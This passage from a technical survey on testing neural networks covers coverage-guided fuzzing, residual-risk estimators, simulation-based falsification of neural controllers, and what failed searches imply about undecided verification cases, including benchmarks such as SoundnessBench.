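Coverage criteria can't rule out violations but may still help find them, although the evidence is mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a broader test. They modified two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over each layer and so raises neuron coverage. They used the modified attacks to generate 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that classify digits or photographs, or steer a car.

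They then checked whether test suites with higher coverage were better, in 64 combinations of settings. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack's success rate in only 2 of the 64, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. Its correlation with naturalness was negative in 44 combinations and strongly positive in one.

These results are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal for an attack, but weaker evidence about coverage in general, because the added coverage term competes with the attack's main aim and some loss of success is expected. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

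*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) suggests that code coverage works partly because inputs that follow the same path usually behave alike, so one test can stand for many. Adversarial inputs break this assumption because an image and its counterexample can activate nearly the same units and still get different answers.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that coverage-driven test generation uncovered fewer defects than gradient attacks and improved robustness less. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They also found that retraining a network on the results of gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, even when those methods were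 limited to the smooth kinds of change that gradient attacks make. The two approaches therefore seem to find partly different defects, which makes a coverage-guided fuzzer worth trying on cases where gradient attacks have failed.

Other researchers replied to the critics by designing better criteria. The best known is NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has no thresholds and measures how much the outputs of each layer vary and how they vary together. For a single unit, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Kim and colleagues object that this is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

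Yuan and colleagues foresaw this, so they ignore any test that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC ends at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but at 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the value by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no upper limit, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still help guide a test generator.

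Researchers are still interested in such criteria. The main reason, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that internal states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to be associated with errors on unusual inputs. That is a sensible reason to explore those states, but it doesn't make a coverage percentage evidence of safety.

For an undecided case, it seems best to use coverage to keep the test inputs varied and the margin to guide the search toward a counterexample. A fuzzer can choose seeds the way BaB-Attack chooses near-misses, by looking for low margins and different on/off patterns. Fuzzing is most promising for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks on which TensorFuzz beat every gradient attack, and for systems that surround the network with ordinary, heavily branching code.

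### Estimating what a campaign has missed

When a testing campaign ends without a violation, an engineer would like to know how likely the next test is to find one. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate this. Biologists who catch insects in a forest can use how often they caught each species to estimate how many species they missed. If they caught many species only once, there are probably many more to discover.

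The calculation is known as the Good-Turing estimate, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. Suppose that each test shows exactly one behaviour, such as one path through a program, and that behaviour *i* has the same probability p_i in every test, whatever the other tests show. It is still unseen after *n* tests with probability (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The probability that the next test shows something new, called the discovery probability, is therefore on average

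Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ.

Now count the behaviours that the campaign has seen exactly once, and call their number f₁. Any of the *n* tests could have been the one that showed behaviour *i*, and the other n − 1 must have shown something else, so this happens with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all behaviours and dividing by *n* gives

E[f₁] / n = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is exactly the average discovery probability after n − 1 tests. One more test hardly changes it, so f₁/n is a good estimate.

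For example, suppose ten tests show behaviour A six times, B twice, and C and D once each. Then f₁ = 2, and the estimated probability that the next test shows a new behaviour is 2/10. Leaving out each test in turn gives the same estimate, because two of the ten tests, the ones that showed C and D, showed a behaviour that none of the other nine did.

The residual risk is the probability that the next test finds a first violation. It can't exceed the discovery probability, because a first violation would be a new behaviour. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that the estimate of the discovery probability becomes far too high when a single test shows many new behaviours. In their example, 99 tests of a program leave 4 blocks of code that only one test has run, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth test enters a rarely used part of the program and runs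 over a thousand new blocks. The estimate jumps to 1021/100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability.

To correct this, they count tests instead of blocks. They divide the number of tests that contain at least one block seen only once by the total number of tests, which here gives 3/100 = 0.03. In blackbox fuzzing of eight real programs, the new estimate's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost 6 hours. The correction matters for networks too, because one input can switch on thousands of units.

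### Why a guided fuzzer makes the estimate too low

The derivation assumes that every behaviour keeps the same probability throughout the campaign. This is roughly true of a blackbox fuzzer, but a greybox fuzzer changes the probabilities whenever it stores a new seed. In the three-byte program, the first seed has no correct bytes, so a single change can't cause the crash. Once the fuzzer has stored an input with two correct bytes, each run from that seed has a 1 in 768 chance of causing the crash.

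The same example shows why the estimate is too low. When the fuzzer gets the second byte right, it has seen a new line of code exactly once, and it stores the input. About a third of the changes to that input alter the third byte and keep the first two, so one of the next few runs will probably reach the same line again. Soon the fuzzer has seen no line exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the fuzzer is now close to finding the crash.

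*STADS* reported good estimates even for AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach it. Böhme and colleagues call the cause adaptive bias. In a simulation from this work, reported by Liyanage, the probability of finding a particular bug rose as the fuzzer added seeds. The researchers' analysis shows that the bias shrinks over time, under assumptions that Liyanage considers realistic.

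They propose two corrections. The reset estimator counts only behaviours seen once since the fuzzer added one of its latest seeds, because the probabilities have changed less over that period. The mean local estimator keeps a separate count for each seed and computes

Σ_s q_s · f₁(s) / n(s),

where q_s is the probability that the fuzzer picks seed *s* next, n(s) is the number of tests it has made from that seed, and f₁(s) is the number of behaviours that exactly one of those tests showed. Seeds with no such behaviours, or with no tests yet, get a small or large default value instead of zero.

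Suppose the fuzzer picks an old seed 90 per cent of the time and a new one 10 per cent of the time. The old seed's 900 tests have produced 9 behaviours seen once, and the new seed's 20 tests have produced 5. The mean local estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.034. Pooling all the tests would give at most 14/920 = 0.015, because most of the tests came from the old seed and the new seed's higher rate would have little effect.

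In the first experiments, with the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer, the mean local estimator almost never underestimated the discovery probability. Lee and Böhme later tested both corrections in 24-hour campaigns on their eight programs. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their formula, as written, divides a count from the latest period by the number of all tests so far, which alone would make the estimate too low. The mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or about 33 with their correction for behaviours that occur together. The corrected mean local estimator is the better choice for an engineer, since overestimating the risk wastes computing time but doesn't create false confidence.

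Liyanage also reports a way to predict the discovery probability, which falls almost in a straight line on logarithmic axes as the number of tests grows. For most programs, lines fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion tests explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. Such predictions could help an engineer decide whether another week of fuzzing is worthwhile.

All these estimates come from ordinary software, and applying them to networks requires choosing what counts as a behaviour. If every on/off pattern counts, nearly every test of a large network may produce a new one, and the estimate stays close to 1. If only single units count, the fuzzer will soon have covered each one many times, and the estimate falls to zero.

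The narrow dip shows how misleading a zero can be. After 10,000 uniformly random tests, each of the four patterns has usually appeared at least several times, so f₁ = 0. About one in six such campaigns also finds no violation, although each test has a probability of 0.00018 of finding one. Lee and Böhme replace a count of zero with one to be safe, but the resulting estimate of 1/10,000 = 0.0001 is still too low. The estimate fails because the violations share their patterns with harmless inputs, so they don't show up as rare patterns. Independent random samples allow a bound that doesn't depend on the choice of behaviours, as a later section explains.

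Even an accurate estimate applies only to the fuzzer's next test. A fuzzer that favours unusual inputs may find violations far more often than they would occur in use. If it starts from unsuitable seeds, it may never generate the inputs that cause problems in normal operation.

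## Search by simulation when the network controls a machine

So far, a counterexample has been a single input on which the network gives a forbidden output. When a network controls a vehicle or an aircraft, one bad output may be harmless, but a series of slightly wrong ones can cause a crash. The property therefore concerns the machine's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. A case now includes a model of the machine and a set of starting states, and a counterexample is a starting state from which the trajectory violates the property.

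The network and the machine form a closed loop. At each control step, the network reads the machine's state and issues a command, which changes the state the network reads next.

### Why closed loops leave so much undecided

A verifier follows all the starting states at once. At each step it computes a reachable set, a shape that encloses every state the machine could be in, and uses that set as the input to the next step. If the set also includes states the machine can't reach, that error carries over into later steps.

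Suppose the state *x* starts between −1 and 1, the network returns the command −0.5*x*, and the machine adds the command to the state. The state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic, however, puts the command between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new state between −1.5 and 1.5, because it does not track the command's dependence on the state. The same error occurred with the two-unit network in the first section, but here it recurs at every step. After ten steps, the computed range extends to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 in each direction.

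Current tools use shapes that track such dependencies, but their sets can still grow too fast. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition for closed loops, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. In a spacecraft docking task, the simulated trajectories look stable, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA grows very large over time.

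Splitting the set of starting states helps but takes time. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, took 58 minutes to prove a quadrotor benchmark by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. The table shows five tasks on which at least one tool reached no verdict for the full starting set.

| Task | Proved for the full set by | No verdict for the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | CORA |
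| Robot navigation, standard controller | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| Pole balanced on a cart | none | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | none | CORA, JuliaReach |

Some of these tools proved the property for a smaller starting set. For the pole, CORA shrank each of the four ranges to 40 per cent, so its proof covers 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, of the original volume. For docking, JuliaReach halved two of the four ranges, which leaves three quarters of the volume undecided. For the quadrotor, it shrank six ranges a hundredfold, so its proof covers a trillionth of the volume. These networks have at most a thousand neurons and none takes images as input, so the tools would probably leave even more undecided for larger controllers.

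Refuting a false property was much easier. JuliaReach refuted an airplane benchmark and one of the two pendulum benchmarks by simulating from the corner of the starting set where every coordinate has its highest value. It makes sense to simulate from the corners before trying more elaborate methods.

### A margin for a whole trajectory

A search needs to know how close a harmless trajectory came to a violation. Engineers often write such properties in signal temporal logic, which turns a property and a trajectory into one number, the robustness value. It is positive if the trajectory has the property and negative if it violates it, so it does the job that the margin does for a single input. The rules are short:

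- For "always", take the lowest value over the time interval.
- For "at some point", take the highest.
- For "and", take the lower of the two values, and for "or" the higher.
- For "not", change the sign.

For example, a car approaches an obstacle 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. It reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The property is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

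| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance (m) | 50 | 35 | 22.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Distance minus 5 | 45 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The robustness value is the lowest number in the last row, 7.5. Suppose the car must also slow to below 1 metre per second at some point in these four seconds. The value of that requirement is 1, the highest that 1 minus the speed reaches. The value for both requirements together is the lower of the two, 1. This compares metres with metres per second, so the parts are worth rescaling, as with the drone property in the section on gradient attacks.

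An optimiser treats the simulator as a function from starting state to robustness value and searches for its minimum. For the distance property, raising the starting speed from 15 to 16 lowers the value from 7.5 to 3.4. At 17 the value is −0.9, so that starting state is a counterexample. If the test had reported only "pass" or "fail", the optimiser would have had no reason to try a higher speed after the first two runs. If an input varies during the run, such as the speed of a car in front, the optimiser can choose its values at a few moments and interpolate between them.

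Many simulators provide no gradient, which limits the choice of optimiser. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) reviews the options. Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms search widely but need many simulations. Local methods need fewer but often get stuck in local optima. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. Fitting the model takes time, so this method is mainly useful when each simulation is slow.

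### Searching only where perception matters

A camera makes the space of inputs enormous. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied an emergency brake that receives colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which allows 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that range, the brake depends on a neural network to recognise a car ahead. The braking car starts at no more than 40 miles per hour and no more than 60 metres behind a stationary car. The property is that the distance between them always stays above zero.

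Their method, compositional falsification, leaves the pictures out at first:

1. Simulate the system with a perfect network, which always recognises the car, and record which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect network but not with the wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty.
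4. Look for pictures in this region that the real network gets wrong, and simulate the whole system with them.

If a combination fails even with perfect perception, it is a counterexample, but the network does not cause the failure. Combinations that are safe even when the network is always wrong need no search, provided that no mixture of right and wrong answers is worse than constant error. This assumption is plausible for a brake, where the worst mistake is to miss the obstacle throughout, but less so for a car that swerves, since a network that keeps changing its answer could steer it back into the obstacle. The borders of the map of safe combinations are also approximate, because the map comes from sampled simulations.

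For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues generated road scenes by varying the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 1,000 evenly spread scenes and fitted a simple function that predicts where it misses the car. The function disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7 per cent of 300 random test scenes. It showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggested what pictures to try. The table gives the results of the full simulations.

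| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |

The first three runs end in a collision. The distance can fall far below zero because the simulated car drives on through the obstacle. The other three candidates were harmless.

Dreossi and colleagues ran a further test, which confirmed that the collisions happened because AlexNet missed the car. They moved the car sideways in the picture, to a position where they expected AlexNet to recognise it, and left speed and distance unchanged. The value rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in another.

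They also found an isolated error in a newer classifier, Inception-v3. The error occurs in a scene that corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the brake relies on radar, so it has no effect. In an attack on the classifier alone, it would have counted as a success. If a verifier has left thousands of image cases undecided, an engineer can use the region of uncertainty to choose which ones are worth a long search.

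The method's weak point is that the researchers set the link between pictures and distances by hand. A simulator that renders the camera's view from the car's position provides this link automatically. Dreossi and colleagues used such a simulator in a second study, with a small network trained to recognise cows on the road. Most of the misclassified images they tried led the car to hit the cow.

### Mapping the space with a statistical model

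An optimiser that finds no violation gives the engineer little more than the lowest value it found. Part-X also estimates how much of the starting space violates the property, and where. It divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to each one. Each Gaussian process matches the simulated values and gives a prediction m(x) at every other point, with a standard error s(x) that is larger far from the simulated points.

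In each unclassified box, Part-X first spreads some simulations evenly and then chooses more by expected improvement,

EI(x) = (f* − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (f* − m)/s,

where f* is the lowest value found in the box so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose f* is 3. A point with a prediction of 4 and a standard error of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.004. One with a worse prediction of 5 but a standard error of 4 has 0.79, so Part-X simulates that one first.

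Part-X then labels the box:

- satisfying, if m(x) − 1.96 s(x) is above zero throughout the box
- violating, if m(x) + 1.96 s(x) is below zero throughout
- unclassified otherwise

If the predictions in a box are at least 6 and the standard errors at most 2, the lower limit is at least 6 − 3.92 = 2.08 and the box is satisfying. A point with a prediction of 6 and a standard error of 4 has a lower limit of −1.84, so a box that contains such a point can't be satisfying. Part-X cuts unclassified boxes in two and repeats the process until it runs out of simulations or the boxes become too small. It also keeps sampling the labelled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

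Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic system meant to keep it from hitting the ground. The search varied the starting roll, pitch and yaw, and checked whether the altitude stayed above zero for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X and uniform random sampling 50 times each, with 5,000 simulations per run.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs with a violation | Random runs with a violation | Violating share of the space, estimated by Part-X |
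|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 0.00069 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.0000049 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.0000042 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.0000033 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000031 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.000000004 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part-X was clearly better at finding rare violations, but at 2,338.4 feet it still missed them in 46 of 50 runs. At 2,338.5 feet it found none and estimated a violating share of about three in a million, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call this kind of result inconclusive and let the engineer decide whether to accept the risk or run more simulations.

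The labels are statistical judgements, not proofs, and they can be wrong, as the narrow dip from the section on handovers shows. Forty random samples have a 92 per cent chance of all missing the dip. If they do, every simulated value is 1, so the model predicts 1 everywhere with almost no uncertainty, and Part-X would label the whole space satisfying.

Pedrielli and colleagues do prove bounds on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly, but these rest on strong assumptions, such as that the settings of each Gaussian process are known. In practice, Part-X has to estimate them from the same samples. The bounds are also weak when samples are few. They hold with a probability of at least the product of (1 − δ) over the labelled boxes, where

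δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n.

Here *n* is the number of samples in the box, α is the chosen significance level and *p* is a probability that the model supplies. With 40 samples and α = 0.05, δ is at least 0.28 even if *p* is 1. For ten such boxes, the product is at most 0.04, which is almost no guarantee. With 1,000 samples in each box, the product could reach 0.84.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also divides the space into safe, unsafe and unknown parts, but depends less on the model's accuracy. Conformal inference measures the model's errors on simulations not used to fit it, and widens the predicted range accordingly. A poor model therefore gives a wider range with the same guarantee. The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn starting state, not to every state in the region, so the method can still miss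 a small pocket of violations. A later section covers bounds that need no model.

### Guiding the search when the controller learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, often in a simulator. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines a verifier and a falsifier for such controllers. The method first groups the states in recorded trajectories into the nodes of a small graph, whose edges give the observed probabilities of moving between groups. A second network, the risk critic, estimates the future safety risk of each action, and nodes with a high estimate count as unsafe. Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models, then computes whether the controller has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe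 node.

The graph may lack transitions that never occurred in the recordings, so a pass from Storm doesn't rule out a violation. After a pass, the falsifier simulates the controller from the recorded states with the highest risk. Five further networks are trained on the recordings, and close agreement between them indicates that a state resembles the recorded ones. When they agree closely, the falsifier shifts the state towards states whose outcome the controller predicts badly. It reports a violation when the critic's estimate crosses a threshold.

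With 100 simulated runs per task, the search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, while Storm found 5 to 11 per task. Le and colleagues then added a safety shield, which hands control to a more cautious controller whenever the critic's estimate is too high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task. This is good evidence that violations can remain even when a check of a simplified graph finds none.

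The violation counts are less informative because a "violation" here is a high risk estimate from the critic, not a simulated collision, and the search starts where that estimate is already highest. The machine may also be unable to reach a given shifted state. An engineer should therefore simulate each reported violation from a permitted starting state and check whether a collision occurs.

Le and colleagues also prove that their method misses a violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk. This assumption is hard to justify, since they use the falsifier because the graph may be incomplete. In a third task, insulin dosing, the graph's action matched the controller's in only 37 per cent of its nodes.

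### Errors in the simulator

A simulator moves forward in small time steps, and the step size alone can change the verdict. The simplest scheme, forward Euler, uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. For the braking car above, one-second steps give a braking distance of 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres instead of 22.5. The robustness value falls from 7.5 to 0, so a safe trajectory appears to be a counterexample. With steps of a tenth of a second, the error shrinks to 0.75 metres.

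Some tools in the 2026 competition guard against numerical error. If CORA finds a violation in a simulation, it recomputes that run as a reachable set, which encloses the exact solution of the equations. In the F-16 results at 2,338.4 feet, the worst violation that Part-X found was 0.04 feet below ground, or about 1.2 centimetres. It is a real counterexample only if the simulator's numerical error is smaller than that.

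The way a tool models the timing of the control loop can also affect the result. In most of the competition's benchmarks, the network issues a command at fixed intervals and the machine holds it until the next one. The tool immrax instead models the network as responding continuously. For a single pendulum with a control interval of 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved the property and immrax refuted it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to immrax's continuous model. Digital controllers normally work at intervals, so for most machines the proof would be the relevant result.

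Numerical checks can't reveal that the equations are wrong. For example, if a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3.5 metres per second squared, the robustness value falls from 7.5 to −2.1. To account for such errors, the optimiser can vary uncertain quantities, such as road grip or sensor delay, as additional inputs. A verifier can also include a bounded error in the equations, as in the competition's unicycle benchmark. But JuliaReach modelled that error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run.

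If an engineer knows roughly how large the simulator's error can be, any starting state whose robustness value is closer to zero than that error should stay undecided. Replaying a counterexample on the real machine, where this is safe, shows whether it is a false alarm. If the simulator misses a violation, there is no counterexample to replay, so the engineer also has to compare ordinary simulated trajectories with recordings from the machine.

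## What a failed search says about a single undecided case

The property in an undecided case either holds or doesn't, so a failed search changes only how likely an engineer should think a violation is. The more likely the search was to find a violation if one existed, the larger that change should be.

### The update

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the case is false, meaning that its region contains a counterexample. Let *s* be the search's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a counterexample in a false case. A case can come through the search without a counterexample in two ways. It may be false and the search missed the violation, which has probability p(1 − s). Or it may be true, which has probability 1 − p, and then there is nothing to find. By Bayes' rule,

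P(false, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − s) / ( p(1 − s) + 1 − p ).

This assumes that the search never reports a false counterexample, which replaying each one should ensure.

If 200 of 1,000 undecided cases are false (p = 0.2), a search that refutes 90% of false cases (s = 0.9) leaves 20 false cases among the remaining 820, so the probability that a remaining case is false is 0.024. With s = 0.5, the search leaves 100 false cases among 900, which raises that probability to 0.11.

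The rule is simpler in odds, the ratio of false cases to true ones. A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − s. In this example the odds start at 0.25, and a search with s = 0.9 cuts them to 0.025. The search would need s = 0.996 to reduce the probability of a false case to 1 in 1,000. Both *p* and *s* are hard to obtain, and plausible-looking values can be badly wrong.

### The failed proof is evidence too

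The share of false cases among all cases is usually too low to use as *p* for undecided cases, because a sound verifier removes many true cases by proving them but never proves a false one.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are false, and the verifier proves 90 per cent of the true ones and refutes none of the false ones. This leaves 95 true cases and 50 false ones undecided, so *p* is 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among all 1,000 cases. A search with a sensitivity of 90 per cent then refutes 45 of the 50 false cases. Five of the 100 cases still undecided are false, so a failed search only brings the probability that a case is false back to the 5 per cent it was before the verifier ran.

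How much evidence a failed proof provides depends on why it failed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* proposes five measurements of a case that need no verifier. One is the lowest margin in a sample of inputs, and another is how far the interval-arithmetic bound lies below that margin. For the last 16 problems in a set of handwritten-digit classifiers, this gap was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin. With bounds that loose, a verifier will probably time out whether the property is true or false, so the timeout is weak evidence either way. A timeout gives more reason to suspect that the property is false when the verifier can usually compute tight bounds for the network.

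### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

Measuring sensitivity requires cases known to be false. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every case in several benchmarks, so its verdicts identify the false cases there and can be used to grade a weaker tool. The table shows how SobolBox, the sampling-based entrant, compares with those verdicts, based on results from Kaulen and colleagues. It covers the benchmarks with at least ten false cases. The last column gives the share of false cases among those that SobolBox did not refute.

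| Benchmark | Inputs | False cases | Refuted by SobolBox | Sensitivity | False among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17 | 17 | 100% | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 43 | 91% | 3% |
| Image generation | 5 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 18% |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 23 | 15 | 65% | 17% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 647 | 215 | 33% | 50% |
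| Logic formulas encoded as networks | 2–100 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 44% |

The same program's sensitivity ranges from 20 to 100 per cent. The number of inputs explains part of this variation, but SobolBox did better with hundreds of inputs than with 30. An engineer who measured a sensitivity of 91 per cent on collision avoidance and applied it to the sentence classifiers would conclude that 11 per cent of the unrefuted cases were false, when in fact 50 per cent were.

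These figures also include false cases that are easy to refute. Few of those remain among undecided cases, because most verifiers run an attack before they try to prove anything. Suppose there are 250 false cases. An attack finds a counterexample 99 per cent of the time in 200 of them, and 2 per cent of the time in the other 50. It refutes about 199 cases, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, and leaves about 2 easy cases and 49 hard ones. A second run with new random starts would refute about 3 of these 51, a sensitivity of 6 per cent.

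If the verifier has also left 100 true cases undecided, the second run lowers the probability that a remaining case is false from 34 to 32 per cent. An engineer who still assumed the search had an 80 per cent success rate would estimate that probability at 9 per cent.

More runs of the same attack hardly help. If *d* is the probability that one run succeeds on a false case, then *k* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. The overall miss rate is the average of this probability over all false cases, and as *k* grows, the cases with a tiny *d* dominate it. For the original 250 cases, ten runs still miss 16 per cent, whereas raising the first run's miss rate of 20 per cent to the tenth power would suggest about one in ten million.

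In a small test, Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on a network with planted counterexamples. Each run refuted five or six of the nine false cases (55.6 or 66.7 per cent). If every case had the same 60 per cent chance of being refuted in every run, five counts this close together would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. The runs therefore probably refuted mostly the same cases.

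A second search of a different kind is more useful, and it gives a rough estimate of the first one's sensitivity. Suppose a gradient attack refutes 40 undecided cases and a search over on/off patterns refutes 20, with 15 cases in common. The gradient attack found 15 of the other method's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 75 per cent. This estimate is probably too high, because cases that are easy for one method are often easy for the other. It also doesn't account for cases that both methods miss. Two gradient attacks are a particularly poor pair, since masked gradients can make both fail.

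### False cases that survive strong attacks

SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, avoids the problem of unknown answers by planting counterexamples. Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers with one of two random labels. Each of the 26 networks gets 20 inputs, and the regions around them don't overlap. For ten of these inputs, Zhou and colleagues choose a point near a corner of the region, where every coordinate differs from the input's by at least 98 per cent of the permitted distance, and train the network to misclassify that point.

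The training loss has two parts. One rewards the network for giving the wrong class the higher score at the planted point, but only up to a lead of 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. The other is adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches all 20 regions with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learns to correctly classify the points that PGD reaches. At first, the corrections from one round kept undoing earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on PGD's results from the latest 300 rounds together.

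Both devices mattered in tests on small convolutional networks. On average, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the limit on the lead, and at most 1.2 without it. Using PGD's results from only the latest round left none hidden.

All 260 planted points became real counterexamples. AutoAttack or the long PGD attack described in the first section succeeded in 54 of these cases, a sensitivity of 21 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues dropped them. The other 260 inputs have no planted counterexample, so half of all cases were known to be false before the attacks. Of the 466 cases that remained, 206, or 44 per cent, were known to be false. A failed search with AutoAttack and five million PGD steps per case therefore lowered the probability that a case was false from 50 to 44 per cent. The true probabilities may be slightly higher, since the unplanted cases could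 contain counterexamples that nobody has found.

The planted counterexamples lie on average 0.00026 from correctly classified inputs in a network with average pooling, and 0.00073 in a vision transformer. The pooling network takes 25 input values and its regions extend 0.5 each way, so a box extending 0.00026 each way fills about 10⁻⁸² of a region's volume. Random sampling has no realistic chance of hitting a pocket of counterexamples that small.

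The verifiers, which had 100 seconds per case, also missed most of the 206. The published percentages imply that α,β-CROWN refuted about 10 when it split on hidden units, and that PyRAT refuted none. But sensitivity can change quickly. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 false cases in a version of the benchmark. Its developers had proposed that benchmark, so the result may be weak evidence of how well it finds other hidden counterexamples. On the 2026 version, it refuted 45 of 60.

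SoundnessBench also exposed verifiers that reported false cases as proved. Besides the average-pooling bug described earlier, the 2023 version of Marabou reported as proved all ten planted cases for a network with tanh units and 19 of 20 for the vision transformers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) traces the vision-transformer errors to the step where Marabou passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. Gurobi can report that no solution exists on benchmarks where counterexamples should exist, and the underlying cause was still unknown.

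A verifier that passes the benchmark may still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues modified two verifiers to discard some of their new subproblems at random. On four networks, the verifiers had to discard between 38 and 45 per cent before they reported one false case as proved.

It is unclear how common such well-hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks. Planting them took special training, which suggests that they are rare. But BaB-Attack did find some in ordinary image classifiers, refuting 88 of 3,200 hard cases after strong attacks had failed.

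### True cases that verifiers can't prove

A case can also stay undecided although its property is true. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents VeriStress-GT, a set of 225 cases built so that the property should hold, and so that a simple argument outside the verifier usually proves it. One construction, mentioned earlier, uses the fact that a convex function is highest at a corner of a box. The main others work as follows:

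- **Opposed units:** Two hidden units receive γ + z and γ − z, where γ is a small positive number and *z* depends on the input. The two values add up to 2γ, so at least one is always γ or more.
- **Paired channels:** Two units receive the same signal, but one adds a larger constant. Its output can never be the smaller of the two.
- **Collapse:** The first layers map the whole region to a single point. However large the rest of the network is, its output can't vary.
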